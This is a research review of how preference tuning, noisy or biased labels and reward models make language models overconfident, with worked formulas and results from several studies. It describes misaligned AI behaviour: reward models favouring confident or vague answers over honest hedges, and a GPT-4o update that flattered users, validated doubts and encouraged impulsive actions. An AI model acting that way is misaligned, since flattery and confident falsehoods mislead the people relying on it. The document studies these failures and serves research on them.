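| Llama 3 8B, direct | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
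| Llama 3 8B, step by step | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, direct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Mistral 7B, step by step | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their results don't support this as a general claim, because ECE rose in only 11 of the 24 comparisons with the SFT model. Llama's average ECE fell, mainly because its accuracy improved, from 51% to 54% with direct answers and from 58% to 64% with reasoning. Its stated confidence probably rose slightly. Mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it is close to that sum when a model is overconfident throughout. For Llama's direct answers, the sum rose from 94% to 95%.

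The rating instruction had a much larger effect on Llama. Average ECE was 0.05 higher than with ordinary PPO in both answer styles, while accuracy fell by half a point or less. In three of the twelve Llama results, AUROC was exactly 0.5 and ECE equalled the error rate, as would happen if the model rated every answer 10 out of 10. This is good evidence that a biased reward can raise stated confidence when the language model's ratings affect its reward. But the same instruction changed Mistral's average ECE by only about 0.01 in one answer style and less in the other, so the size of the effect depends on the model or its reward model.

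Both repairs reduced overconfidence. Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-M lowered ECE in 23 of 24 cases and PPO-C in all 24, while average accuracy stayed within 2 points of ordinary PPO's. The repairs did less to help the models give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Average AUROC changed by less than 0.03 in three of the table's four rows and rose by about 0.04 in the fourth, Mistral with step-by-step reasoning.

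A DPO version of PPO-M improved ranking more. Applied to a Mistral model already trained with DPO, it raised average AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61 for direct answers and from 0.56 to 0.66 with reasoning. It also lowered average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26 for direct answers and from 0.33 to 0.18 with reasoning. But Leng and colleagues got more than half of this reduction in ECE by continuing ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The clearer labels in those pairs may have helped, or the model may have benefited from further training of any kind.

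### Newer reward models penalise hedges too

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench2 leaderboard and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. Each test compared a plain answer ("The answer is...") with a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). The questions came from four benchmarks of maths, reasoning and general knowledge.

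Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking puts the plain correct answer first, the hedged correct answer second, the hedged wrong answer third and the plain wrong answer last. All five reward models broke this order, generally ranking plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where it ranked the hedged wrong answer higher 63% of the time.

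The reward models' accuracy in preferring correct answers to wrong ones also fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer was hedged. On maths questions, the leaderboard's top model chose the hedged correct answer over the unhedged wrong one only 27% of the time.

| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong answer: before correction | After correction | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged: before correction | After correction |
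|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 27–39% | 44–49% | 9.4 points | -3.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 50–83% | 30.6 points | -1.5 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 60–70% | 23.1 points | 1.8 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 57–80% | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 47–76% | 27.1 points | 0.8 points |

The ranges cover the four benchmarks, and a negative loss means the hedge helped. The oldest model lost least, but its accuracy was often close to chance, so it had less to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B's high leaderboard position shows that a reward model can do well on a standard benchmark and still penalise hedges heavily.

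The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could judge the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of the correct answer 99.7% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it ranked them wrongly. A preference for doubt would have been most useful on the questions whose answers it ranked wrongly.

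### Removing the hedge from the score

The corrected figures in the table come from a method that doesn't retrain the reward model. Before producing a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. Fein and colleagues collected these lists for many hedged answers and for plain versions of the same answers. They subtracted the plain average from the hedged average and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that roughly represents hedging. They then removed that component before the final layer computed the score:

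$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the method removes the component completely, so the score can no longer depend on it. Hedging may still affect the score through other components. The method needed about 500 examples from most of the benchmarks and nearly eliminated the average accuracy loss. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% both before and after.

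The hedged answers in these tests all used the phrase that had defined the direction, so the correction might have removed little more than a reaction to that phrase. To check this, Fein and colleagues took the 257 RewardBench2 cases in which the correction changed the reward model's choice and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed, from 1 to 10. The newly chosen answers averaged 3.29 and the previous choices 2.40, which suggests that the correction also works for other ways of expressing doubt.

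The method worked less consistently on explicit confidence ratings. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred rating and correctness. Fully removing the rating directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, those directions apparently carried useful information about correctness as well as bias. Removing only half of each component left that model's correlation unchanged.

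Fein and colleagues repaired the reward model but didn't train language models on the corrected scores, so their results don't show that such training would make a language model hedge more appropriately.

### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward models may just reflect human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. GPT-4o rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so that both versions contained the side effects of rewriting. Four reward models and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

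To test vagueness, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to research questions as broad overviews that mentioned many points without explaining any. The reward models preferred the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Vagueness differs from hedging because a vague answer can still sound confident. But it makes fewer claims that a rater could check, so a reward that favours it lets a language model score well by sounding authoritative without being informative. The researchers judged these pairs themselves and knew the subject well, so ordinary raters might have been more impressed by the overviews.

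In the test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, the rewritten answers endorsed an opinion in the prompt. Reward models chose these answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. Despite this similar overall rate, they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs, not far below the 50% expected if both chose at random. General-purpose language models, the kind that labelled UltraFeedback, chose the sycophantic version in about 75 to 85% of cases.

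Jargon gave the clearest sign that reward models pick up features from their labels. In a sample of their training data, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, the label favoured that answer 54% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the jargon version 48% of the time, while human judges chose it 21% of the time. In ordinary data, jargon may accompany expertise, and a reward model can learn to reward it even where it adds nothing.

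Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce reward models' preference for features such as vagueness and sycophancy by adding training pairs in which the rejected answer exaggerated the feature. For vagueness, this cut the models' preference by 30 points and their disagreement with people by 23 points. For sycophancy, disagreement rose by 4 points, though with only 100 pairs this could be due to chance. Fein and colleagues also had trouble with sycophancy. Removing a single direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced its agreement with users' wrong suggestions on one benchmark from 37% to 16%, but also reduced its agreement with their correct suggestions from 57% to 17%.

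### When user ratings entered ChatGPT's reward

A similar problem appeared in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

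OpenAI traced part of the problem to a change in the reward. In passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. Users rate a single answer instead of comparing two, but their ratings, like preference pairs, record approval rather than accuracy. A user may well approve of an answer because it agrees with them.

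*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline tests before release did not detect the problem, although some testers felt the model was slightly "off". OpenAI released the update after positive user evaluations in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. If users liked being flattered, those tests had the same bias as the new reward signal and were poorly suited to detecting it.

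The GPT-4o case shows that approval ratings can change a deployed model's behaviour within a single update. Because the case concerns sycophancy rather than measured calibration, it does not show that the ratings made GPT-4o more confident in false answers.

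## What does a wrong or disputed label do to the trained model?

Random labelling errors mostly weaken what a model learns, while errors that most raters share can teach it to prefer a confident falsehood. Both results follow from the formulas for RLHF and DPO, assuming unlimited data and training that reaches the optimum. Real training departs from those assumptions in two ways that affect confidence. Most pairs have only one label, which DPO can keep fitting without limit, and training on a pair also changes the probability of answers outside that pair. The worked examples below use invented numbers to show the size of each effect. Measured results appear with the study that produced them.

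### Random flips weaken a preference

Suppose a fraction $p$ of careful raters would prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and a random slip then reverses each label with probability $\eta$. A recorded label favours $y_1$ if a rater preferred it and made no slip, or preferred $y_2$ and slipped:

$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = (1-2\eta)\,p + \eta$$

If $p = 0.99$ and 20% of labels are flipped, $p'$ is 0.794. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap between the answers is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from $\ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60$ to $\ln(0.794/0.206) = 1.35$.

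Liang and colleagues prove that a model at the minimum of the DPO loss learns exactly this diluted preference. They conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, because the distance from the clean solution grows in proportion to the flip rate. But random flips only move the preference towards 50%, and never past it if fewer than half the labels are reversed, so they can't make the model prefer a false answer when careful raters prefer the true one. Even when every careful rater agrees, flipping 20% of the labels limits $p'$ to 0.8 and the score gap to 1.39.

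A weaker signal can still leave old mistakes in place. Suppose the reference model gives 95% to a false date and 5% to the true one, and $\beta = 1$. Optimal tuning on the clean preference multiplies the odds of the true date by 99, which leaves the false date with 16%. With 20% of labels flipped, the factor is only 3.9, and the false date keeps 83%. A comparison between models trained on clean and noisy labels would therefore find higher confidence in the false date in the noisy one, even though tuning reduced that confidence in both. One must also test the reference model to tell whether tuning on noisy labels created an error or left an existing one in place.

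### Tuning can turn a split vote into near-certainty

Since the score gap is the log odds of the raters' vote, one can put the vote directly into the formula for the optimal model:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a model that starts at 50/50 ends up matching the raters' split, so a 60/40 vote gives 60/40. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10, and the same vote's odds of 1.5 become about 58. The table shows the more popular answer's share of the two answers' combined probability in a model that starts at 50/50.

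| Recorded vote | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 56/44 (a 60/40 vote after 20% flips) | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Random flips reduce the final certainty in every column, but only slightly at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest score, however narrow its lead. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this limit "preference collapse" because the model ignores minority preferences.

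The harm depends on what the raters disagreed about. If both answers are true and 60% of raters prefer the shorter one, a model that gives the shorter one 98% of the time has lost some variety but no accuracy. If the raters were guessing between two dates, the 60/40 vote suggests that few of them knew the answer, yet the model becomes almost certain of whichever date got slightly more votes. Its probability for that date is then a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

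The formula also gives only the odds between whole answers. Moving from 50/50 to 98/2 takes a change of about 4 in the log-probability margin. If two 50-token answers differ throughout, that averages 0.08 per token, which hardly changes any single choice. If they differ only in a date, the whole change applies to the date. The same label can therefore affect the model's confidence in a fact much more when the answers differ only in that fact.

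### A single label sets no limit

The calculations so far assume that the training data contain both kinds of label for a pair, in proportion to the raters' views. Most pairs have only one label. The DPO loss on such a pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin, and its slope is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

A larger margin always lowers the loss. Raters may be split 60/40 on the pair, but if the dataset records only one vote, the loss on that pair doesn't indicate where the model should stop increasing the margin.

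Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, state this as a theorem about facts missing from the reference model, and argue that it drives a model that lacks them towards certainty. The slope has the same sign for every pair, whether or not the model knows the fact, but it shrinks quickly as the margin grows. At a scaled margin ($\beta m$) of 5, a pair has less than 1% of the maximum weight, so growth slows and any real training run ends at a finite margin. How large the margin gets has to be measured, although in their ten-epoch run the gap between the model's top two tokens kept growing.

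The same slope determines which pairs influence training most. A pair that the model contradicts by a scaled margin of 2 has a weight of 0.88, while a pair that it fits by the same margin has a weight of 0.12. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. At the start, all pairs have equal weight, so the wrong labels supply 20% of the total. Once the model has learned the correct pattern with a scaled margin of 1, they supply 40%, and at a margin of 2 they supply 65%. Wrong labels therefore have the most influence late in training, after the model has fitted most of the right ones.

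The two sides balance at a scaled margin of 1.39, the same ceiling as in the first calculation. The wrong labels pull the model back to that point if it has to treat all these pairs alike, which is the case the unlimited-data result describes. A model with enough capacity to treat the pairs separately can instead memorise each wrong label as an exception.

Liang and colleagues argue that DPO's weighting can amplify noise for this reason, and their loss reduces the weight of pairs that the model strongly contradicts. But Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weighting entirely could make the model's output degenerate.

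Changing the shape of the loss can also limit the margin. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) minimises $(\beta m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the IPO inventors' reasoning that without a separate reward model, DPO loses a source of regularisation and may converge to giving one answer every time. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a recorded vote of 60/40, IPO's minimum takes a 50/50 model to 73%, compared with 98% for DPO. But if the pair has only one label, IPO's target is a margin of 5, which still takes the model above 99%. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a simulated choice problem in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

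### When do random errors average out?

Random flips cancel only if the model can combine what it learns from many pairs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) works out how much data that takes. In its mathematical setting, every prompt has the same two one-token answers, each correct for half the prompts, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters. The analysis covers a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays fairly close to its starting value, so the runaway margins of the single-label case don't have time to develop.

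If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the model misranks almost no new pairs until the flip rate $\eta$ comes close to 50%, and more data moves that threshold closer to 50%. With less distinct clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because, as in the first calculation, flips shrink the average signal in each label by a factor of $1-2\eta$ but leave the random scatter about the same, and averaging reduces scatter only with the square root of the number of labels. On this scaling, a dataset with 20% flips needs 2.8 times as many pairs as a clean one, and one with 40% flips needs 25 times as many.

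Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements for the model to agree or disagree with, reversing between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 points. The average representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for a set about willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and 5.1 apart for a set about a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on new pairs began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate on the second set than on the first. The instruction-tuned version of the model separated the two kinds of statement more widely in both sets and its accuracy held up best against the flips, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them least and its accuracy held up worst. The DPO, IPO and SLiC losses all showed similar trends.

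These results support the claim that random noise weakens learning without reversing it, at least when many pairs train the model toward the same behaviour. We can't infer much about confidence from them, because Im and Li counted a pair as correct whenever the tuned model favoured the right answer more than the reference model had, even if the right answer was still unlikely or the wrong one still had a high probability.

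Their setting may also understate how much wrong labels harm factual accuracy. A thousand pairs about safety precautions share a single pattern, so the correct labels can outweigh the wrong ones. But a model learns almost nothing about the date of the Panama Canal from a label on the date of the Suez Canal. If each fact appears in only one or two pairs, there are too few correct labels to outweigh a wrong one. A dataset may contain thousands of comparisons between a hedged and a plain answer, so random errors about style should average out better than random errors about individual facts.

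### What classifiers suggest about memorised labels

DPO treats each pair as a two-way classification problem, in which the model predicts the rater's choice with probability $\sigma(\beta m)$. Ordinary classifiers, such as networks that sort images into categories, face the same difficulty with wrong labels. Their usual training loss, cross-entropy, falls as the network gives more probability to the recorded label, and is lowest on each example only when that probability is 1. A network large enough to memorise its training data can therefore become certain of wrong labels.

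The same wrong labels can make one model overconfident and another underconfident. For example, two image classifiers could be trained on the same data, in which a random 20% of the labels are wrong. The two categories are distinct enough that the training image closest to any new image always truly belongs to the same category. The first classifier memorises the data and copies the label of the closest image with full confidence, so it is confidently wrong on 20% of new images. The second averages over many similar images, so it gives the right category a probability of 80% and is never wrong. Both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.20, the first from overconfidence and the second from underconfidence.

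A real network may behave like either one, depending on its size, its data and how long it trains. Two remedies, stopping training early and modifying the loss, limit how closely a network fits each label. Im and Li note that classifier research has established theoretical robustness guarantees for both.

Another common technique treats high-loss examples as possibly mislabeled, since wrong labels tend to be harder to fit. Liang and colleagues argue that the technique transfers poorly to DPO because human preferences are often close to even. If 30% of labels are reversed and careful raters would split 60/40, their theorem guarantees that a wrong label has a higher loss than a right one only once the model's predicted preferences are within 4 percentage points of the optimum. A model halfway through training is unlikely to be that close.

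A classifier's confidence is the probability $\sigma(\beta m)$, while a language model's confidence in an answer also depends on the margin $m$ but without the scaling by $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, predicting a wrong label with 88% probability requires a margin of 20, which multiplies the odds of the false answer over the true one by nearly 500 million. A model can therefore be only moderately confident about which answer the rater chose and still have an extreme preference between the answers.

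This makes it plausible that memorised labels produce confident errors on the training prompts and close paraphrases. It's less clear why memorising a wrong date for one canal should make the model hallucinate about another. To cause errors on unrelated questions, the wrong labels would have to teach the model something more general, such as a habit of stating answers without hedging.

### A shared bias can reverse the lesson

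Such a habit is what systematic noise would teach. Suppose a pair contains a hedged true answer and a confident false one. Raters check the facts in 20% of cases and then choose correctly 90% of the time. In the remaining 80% they go by impression, and choose the confident answer 70% of the time. The hedged true answer wins in

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

of comparisons, so the false answer wins 58%. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that starts at 50/50 between the two ends with 96% on the false answer. Nobody intended this, and raters who checked the facts nearly always got them right.

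Adding more raters with the same bias doesn't help. If the dataset keeps every vote, the optimal model stays at 96%. Taking a majority vote amplifies the bias, so the false answer wins 65% of the time with five independent raters and about 95% with 101. Collecting more pairs doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the biased preference more precise.

More checking helps, and in this example the outcome is very sensitive to it because tuning amplifies a small majority in either direction. The break-even point comes when raters check a third of the pairs. At 40%, the true answer wins 54% of comparisons, and the same tuning leaves the model with 83% probability on the true answer. Doubling the share of checked pairs thus moves the model from near-certainty in the falsehood to a strong preference for the truth.

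When the true answer is confident and the false one is hedged, the same raters choose correctly 74% of the time. If half the pairs are of this kind and half are the reverse, the average error rate is 42%. That is below the 50% at which random noise would erase the signal, yet the model learns the wrong answer on half the pairs. Also reversing a random 20% of the labels would bring the average error rate closer to 50%, but would reduce the model's final preference for the confident falsehood from 96% to 87%.

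Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold when the flip rate varies from pair to pair, if the average rate is used instead of a single fixed rate. That assumption seems safe only if the errors are unrelated to the pairs' content. They also analysed labels that become less reliable as the two answers get closer in quality, but those errors don't favour either side, and the better answer is still labelled as preferred more than half the time.

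The percentages in this example are invented, but with the 55% win rate estimated earlier from Hosking and colleagues' data, a model trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would still put nearly 90% of the probability on the falsehood.

Each false date appears in few pairs, but every pair contrasts a hedged answer with a confident one. Training is therefore likely to teach confident wording more reliably than any particular date. A model that learned only the wording would answer new questions as it did before, but with fewer hedges.

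### Probability can move to a third answer

The calculations above cover only the two answers in a pair, but a language model can give many others. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, which shifts probability to other answers.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain one way this happens, which they call the squeezing effect. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When training pushes one token down, the update lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own current probability, so the most likely of them gains most.

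Suppose a model is asked what year the Suez Canal opened, and it assigns 70% probability to 1867, 20% to the true year, 1869, 9% to 1870 and 1% to 1859. A correct preference label marks 1859 as the rejected answer. One large push against 1859 (a step of 1 in the raw scores) lowers its probability to 0.2%. The same push raises 1867 from 70% to 80% and lowers the true year from 20% to 14%, so a correct label on one wrong answer has made the model more confident in another.

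In this one-token example, an equally strong push in favour of a preferred year would cancel the squeeze exactly, so only the scores of the preferred and rejected years would change. In longer answers, the two pushes apply after different preceding words and need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect is more complicated with both pushes and whole sequences, so they also looked for it in real training.

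They ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. The preferred answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both all became less likely. But the total log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred answer rose from -113 to -63 over eight passes through the data. SFT had produced a smaller rise for the preferred answers themselves, from -130 to -90.

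This is good evidence that DPO can make a model more certain of what it already favoured. If the model favoured a false date, its confidence in that date could rise even if no label supported it. However, the experiment didn't check whether the favoured tokens were true, and eight passes is a lot for preference tuning.

According to the theory, the squeeze is worst when the rejected answer was already very unlikely, as it often is when another model or a person wrote it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) draws the same connection for models that handle images and text, and calls such answers "easy negatives". A wrong label that rejects the model's most likely answer has a different immediate effect. If the most likely year in the example is true and has a probability of 70%, the same push lowers it to 60% and raises all the alternatives. Squeezing therefore depends on how likely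 the rejected answer was, and correct labels can cause it as easily as wrong ones.

Ren and Sutherland reduced the squeeze by including the rejected answers in SFT, which made those answers more likely when DPO began. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude 60% of the time. Neither figure measures factual accuracy or calibration. Ren and Sutherland also found that SFT made a model more likely to answer one prompt with the training answer to another. They suggest that this effect, which doesn't involve preference labels, may explain some hallucinations.

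The displaced probability can also go to tokens other than the model's earlier favourite. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers and found that the preferred token often became less likely. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. They attribute this to the similar internal representations of "No" and "Never". Raising one while lowering the other largely cancels the update's effect on the features they share, so the update can favour a token with the opposite meaning. The drop was sometimes harmless, as when Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and "Yes" lost nearly all its probability, but much of it went to variants such as lower-case "yes".

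In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they generated two answers and marked a refusal as better than a reply that complied. In over 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals, and a reward model broke the tie. Training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results.

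The choice of winner in a near-tie thus mattered little in this experiment. The harm came from training the model to prefer one of two answers that it represented in nearly the same way. Removing such pairs solved the problem, which more careful relabelling wouldn't do. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar representations, and DPO then increased refusals. Similar wording, which they measured by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict which pairs caused the harm.

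Near-ties are common in preference data, and contradictory labels add to the problem. Razin and colleagues' analysis predicts a larger drop in probability for a preferred answer that is rejected elsewhere in the data. It is less certain whether this displacement also moves probability from true statements to false ones. Their experiments tested agreement and refusal, where opposite answers are easy to identify, and do not show where the probability goes in other settings.

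## Are models more often confidently wrong after preference tuning?

Chat models give confident wrong answers far more often than their base models. In one comparison of five open models, the tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. Preference tuning probably causes part of this increase, but supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning without preference labels and the prompt format also contribute. None of these experiments varied only label quality, so they can't show how much of the increase comes from label noise.

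### Base models start out fairly well calibrated

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that pretrained models gave well-calibrated probabilities on many multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI then compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training (SFT, preference tuning and any later stages) in its technical report on the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite that report as evidence that post-training can harm calibration even while accuracy improves.

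*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why pretraining produces calibrated models. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but only 60% of them are right, shifting some probability to the alternatives would lower its pretraining loss. Training should make that shift, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Preference tuning minimises a different loss, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration afterwards.

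One study sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across four datasets and models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not. Base models also lost calibration when they reasoned step by step, so miscalibration can appear without any tuning.

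Developers now publish little about calibration, so recent evidence comes mostly from outside researchers who test open models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They found results on dozens of benchmarks but no measure of calibration. They describe the review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

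### Five models before and after tuning

Huang and colleagues compared five base models with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. They asked each model 12,509 factual questions from PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They measured a model's confidence as the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer at 95% or above as a confident error. Two annotators checked 500 of these answers and confirmed that 493 were false. In one, Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars* with 99% confidence.

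| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
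| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

A calibrated model should be wrong on at most 5% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence or more. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did. The number of confident errors rose more sharply than the error rate because tuned models also give many more confident answers, including correct ones. LLaMA-3.1-8B made 16 times as many confident errors after tuning because it gave nearly four times as many confident answers (5,592, up from 1,444) and its error rate on those answers was four times as high.

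LLaMA-3.1-8B's ECE rose by 0.24, and about 0.10 of that came from its accuracy falling from 55.3% to 45.6%. The rest must come from higher confidence. If the tuned model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from roughly 55% to 72%.

### The paper's counts conflict

Huang and colleagues' breakdown by dataset covers the same 22,267 questions as their main comparison, but the totals don't match. In the breakdown, Qwen3-8B goes from 92 confident errors to 924, a 10-fold rise instead of a 35-fold one. Mistral-7B goes from 63 to 1,630, a 26-fold rise instead of a 14-fold one.

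The paper's accuracy figures contradict each other. In the main comparison, every tuned model is 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than its base model, but in the breakdown by dataset, every tuned model is 9 to 15 points more accurate on each dataset. Different prompts might explain the conflict. Confident errors rise at least 10-fold in both sets of figures, so the increase looks reliable, though the exact ratios don't. The paper doesn't establish whether tuning made these models wrong more often.

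*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing tuned and base models on the same answers, so accuracy can't change. The study took answers from three tuned models and had each one's base model assign probabilities to the same text. On TriviaQA, the tuned Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.17 on its own answers, while its base model had an ECE of 0.03 on them. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 0.34 and 0.11, and for Olmo2-7B they were 0.21 and 0.03. The base model's probabilities were better calibrated in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

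This is good evidence that tuning raises confidence beyond what accuracy justifies. It may overstate the change a little, since a base model could assign low probability to a chat model's phrasing for reasons unrelated to the facts. Base models were not always well calibrated either, with an ECE of 0.21 to 0.32 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

### How much comes from the prompt format?

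Developers train chat models on a template that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. If the template raises confidence, comparing a base model with a chat model exaggerates the effect of training, so Huang and colleagues tested three tuned models with and without the template.

| Model | Base model | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template | Share of the increase left without the template |
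|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |

The paper attributes most of the overconfidence to changes in the model's weights, but its counts support this only for Mistral, and barely. In the other two models, most of the extra confident errors disappeared when the template was removed. The comparison also doesn't isolate the template's effect, because the base model's prompt included an instruction and two worked examples, while the tuned model without the template was given only the question.

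On multiple-choice questions, the weights matter much more. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran the same three conditions on six pairs of models using MMLU and calculated ECE over the probabilities of all four options. Tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average without the template, and the template added only 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points without the template and another 1.1 with it, so lost knowledge can't explain the worse calibration. The template may matter less here because the answer is a single letter, which leaves no room for a different style of reply.

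Individual models varied widely around the average. Without the template, ECE rose by 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.32 in Gemma 3 4B. Models tuned with broadly similar methods can evidently differ greatly in calibration.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to rate each option, and tuned models using the template had a higher ECE than their base models in all 18 combinations of model and rating method. Part of this gap arose because the models were more confident in an option when the prompt presented it as the assistant's own answer than when it came from the user. Their confidence was higher by an average of 18 points for stated percentages and 27 points on a scale from "very low" to "very high".

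### What changes inside the model?

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a language model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the predicted first token of confident answers settled at around layer 28. The gap between the raw scores of the two leading tokens stayed close to zero up to layer 26, then passed 4 within three layers.

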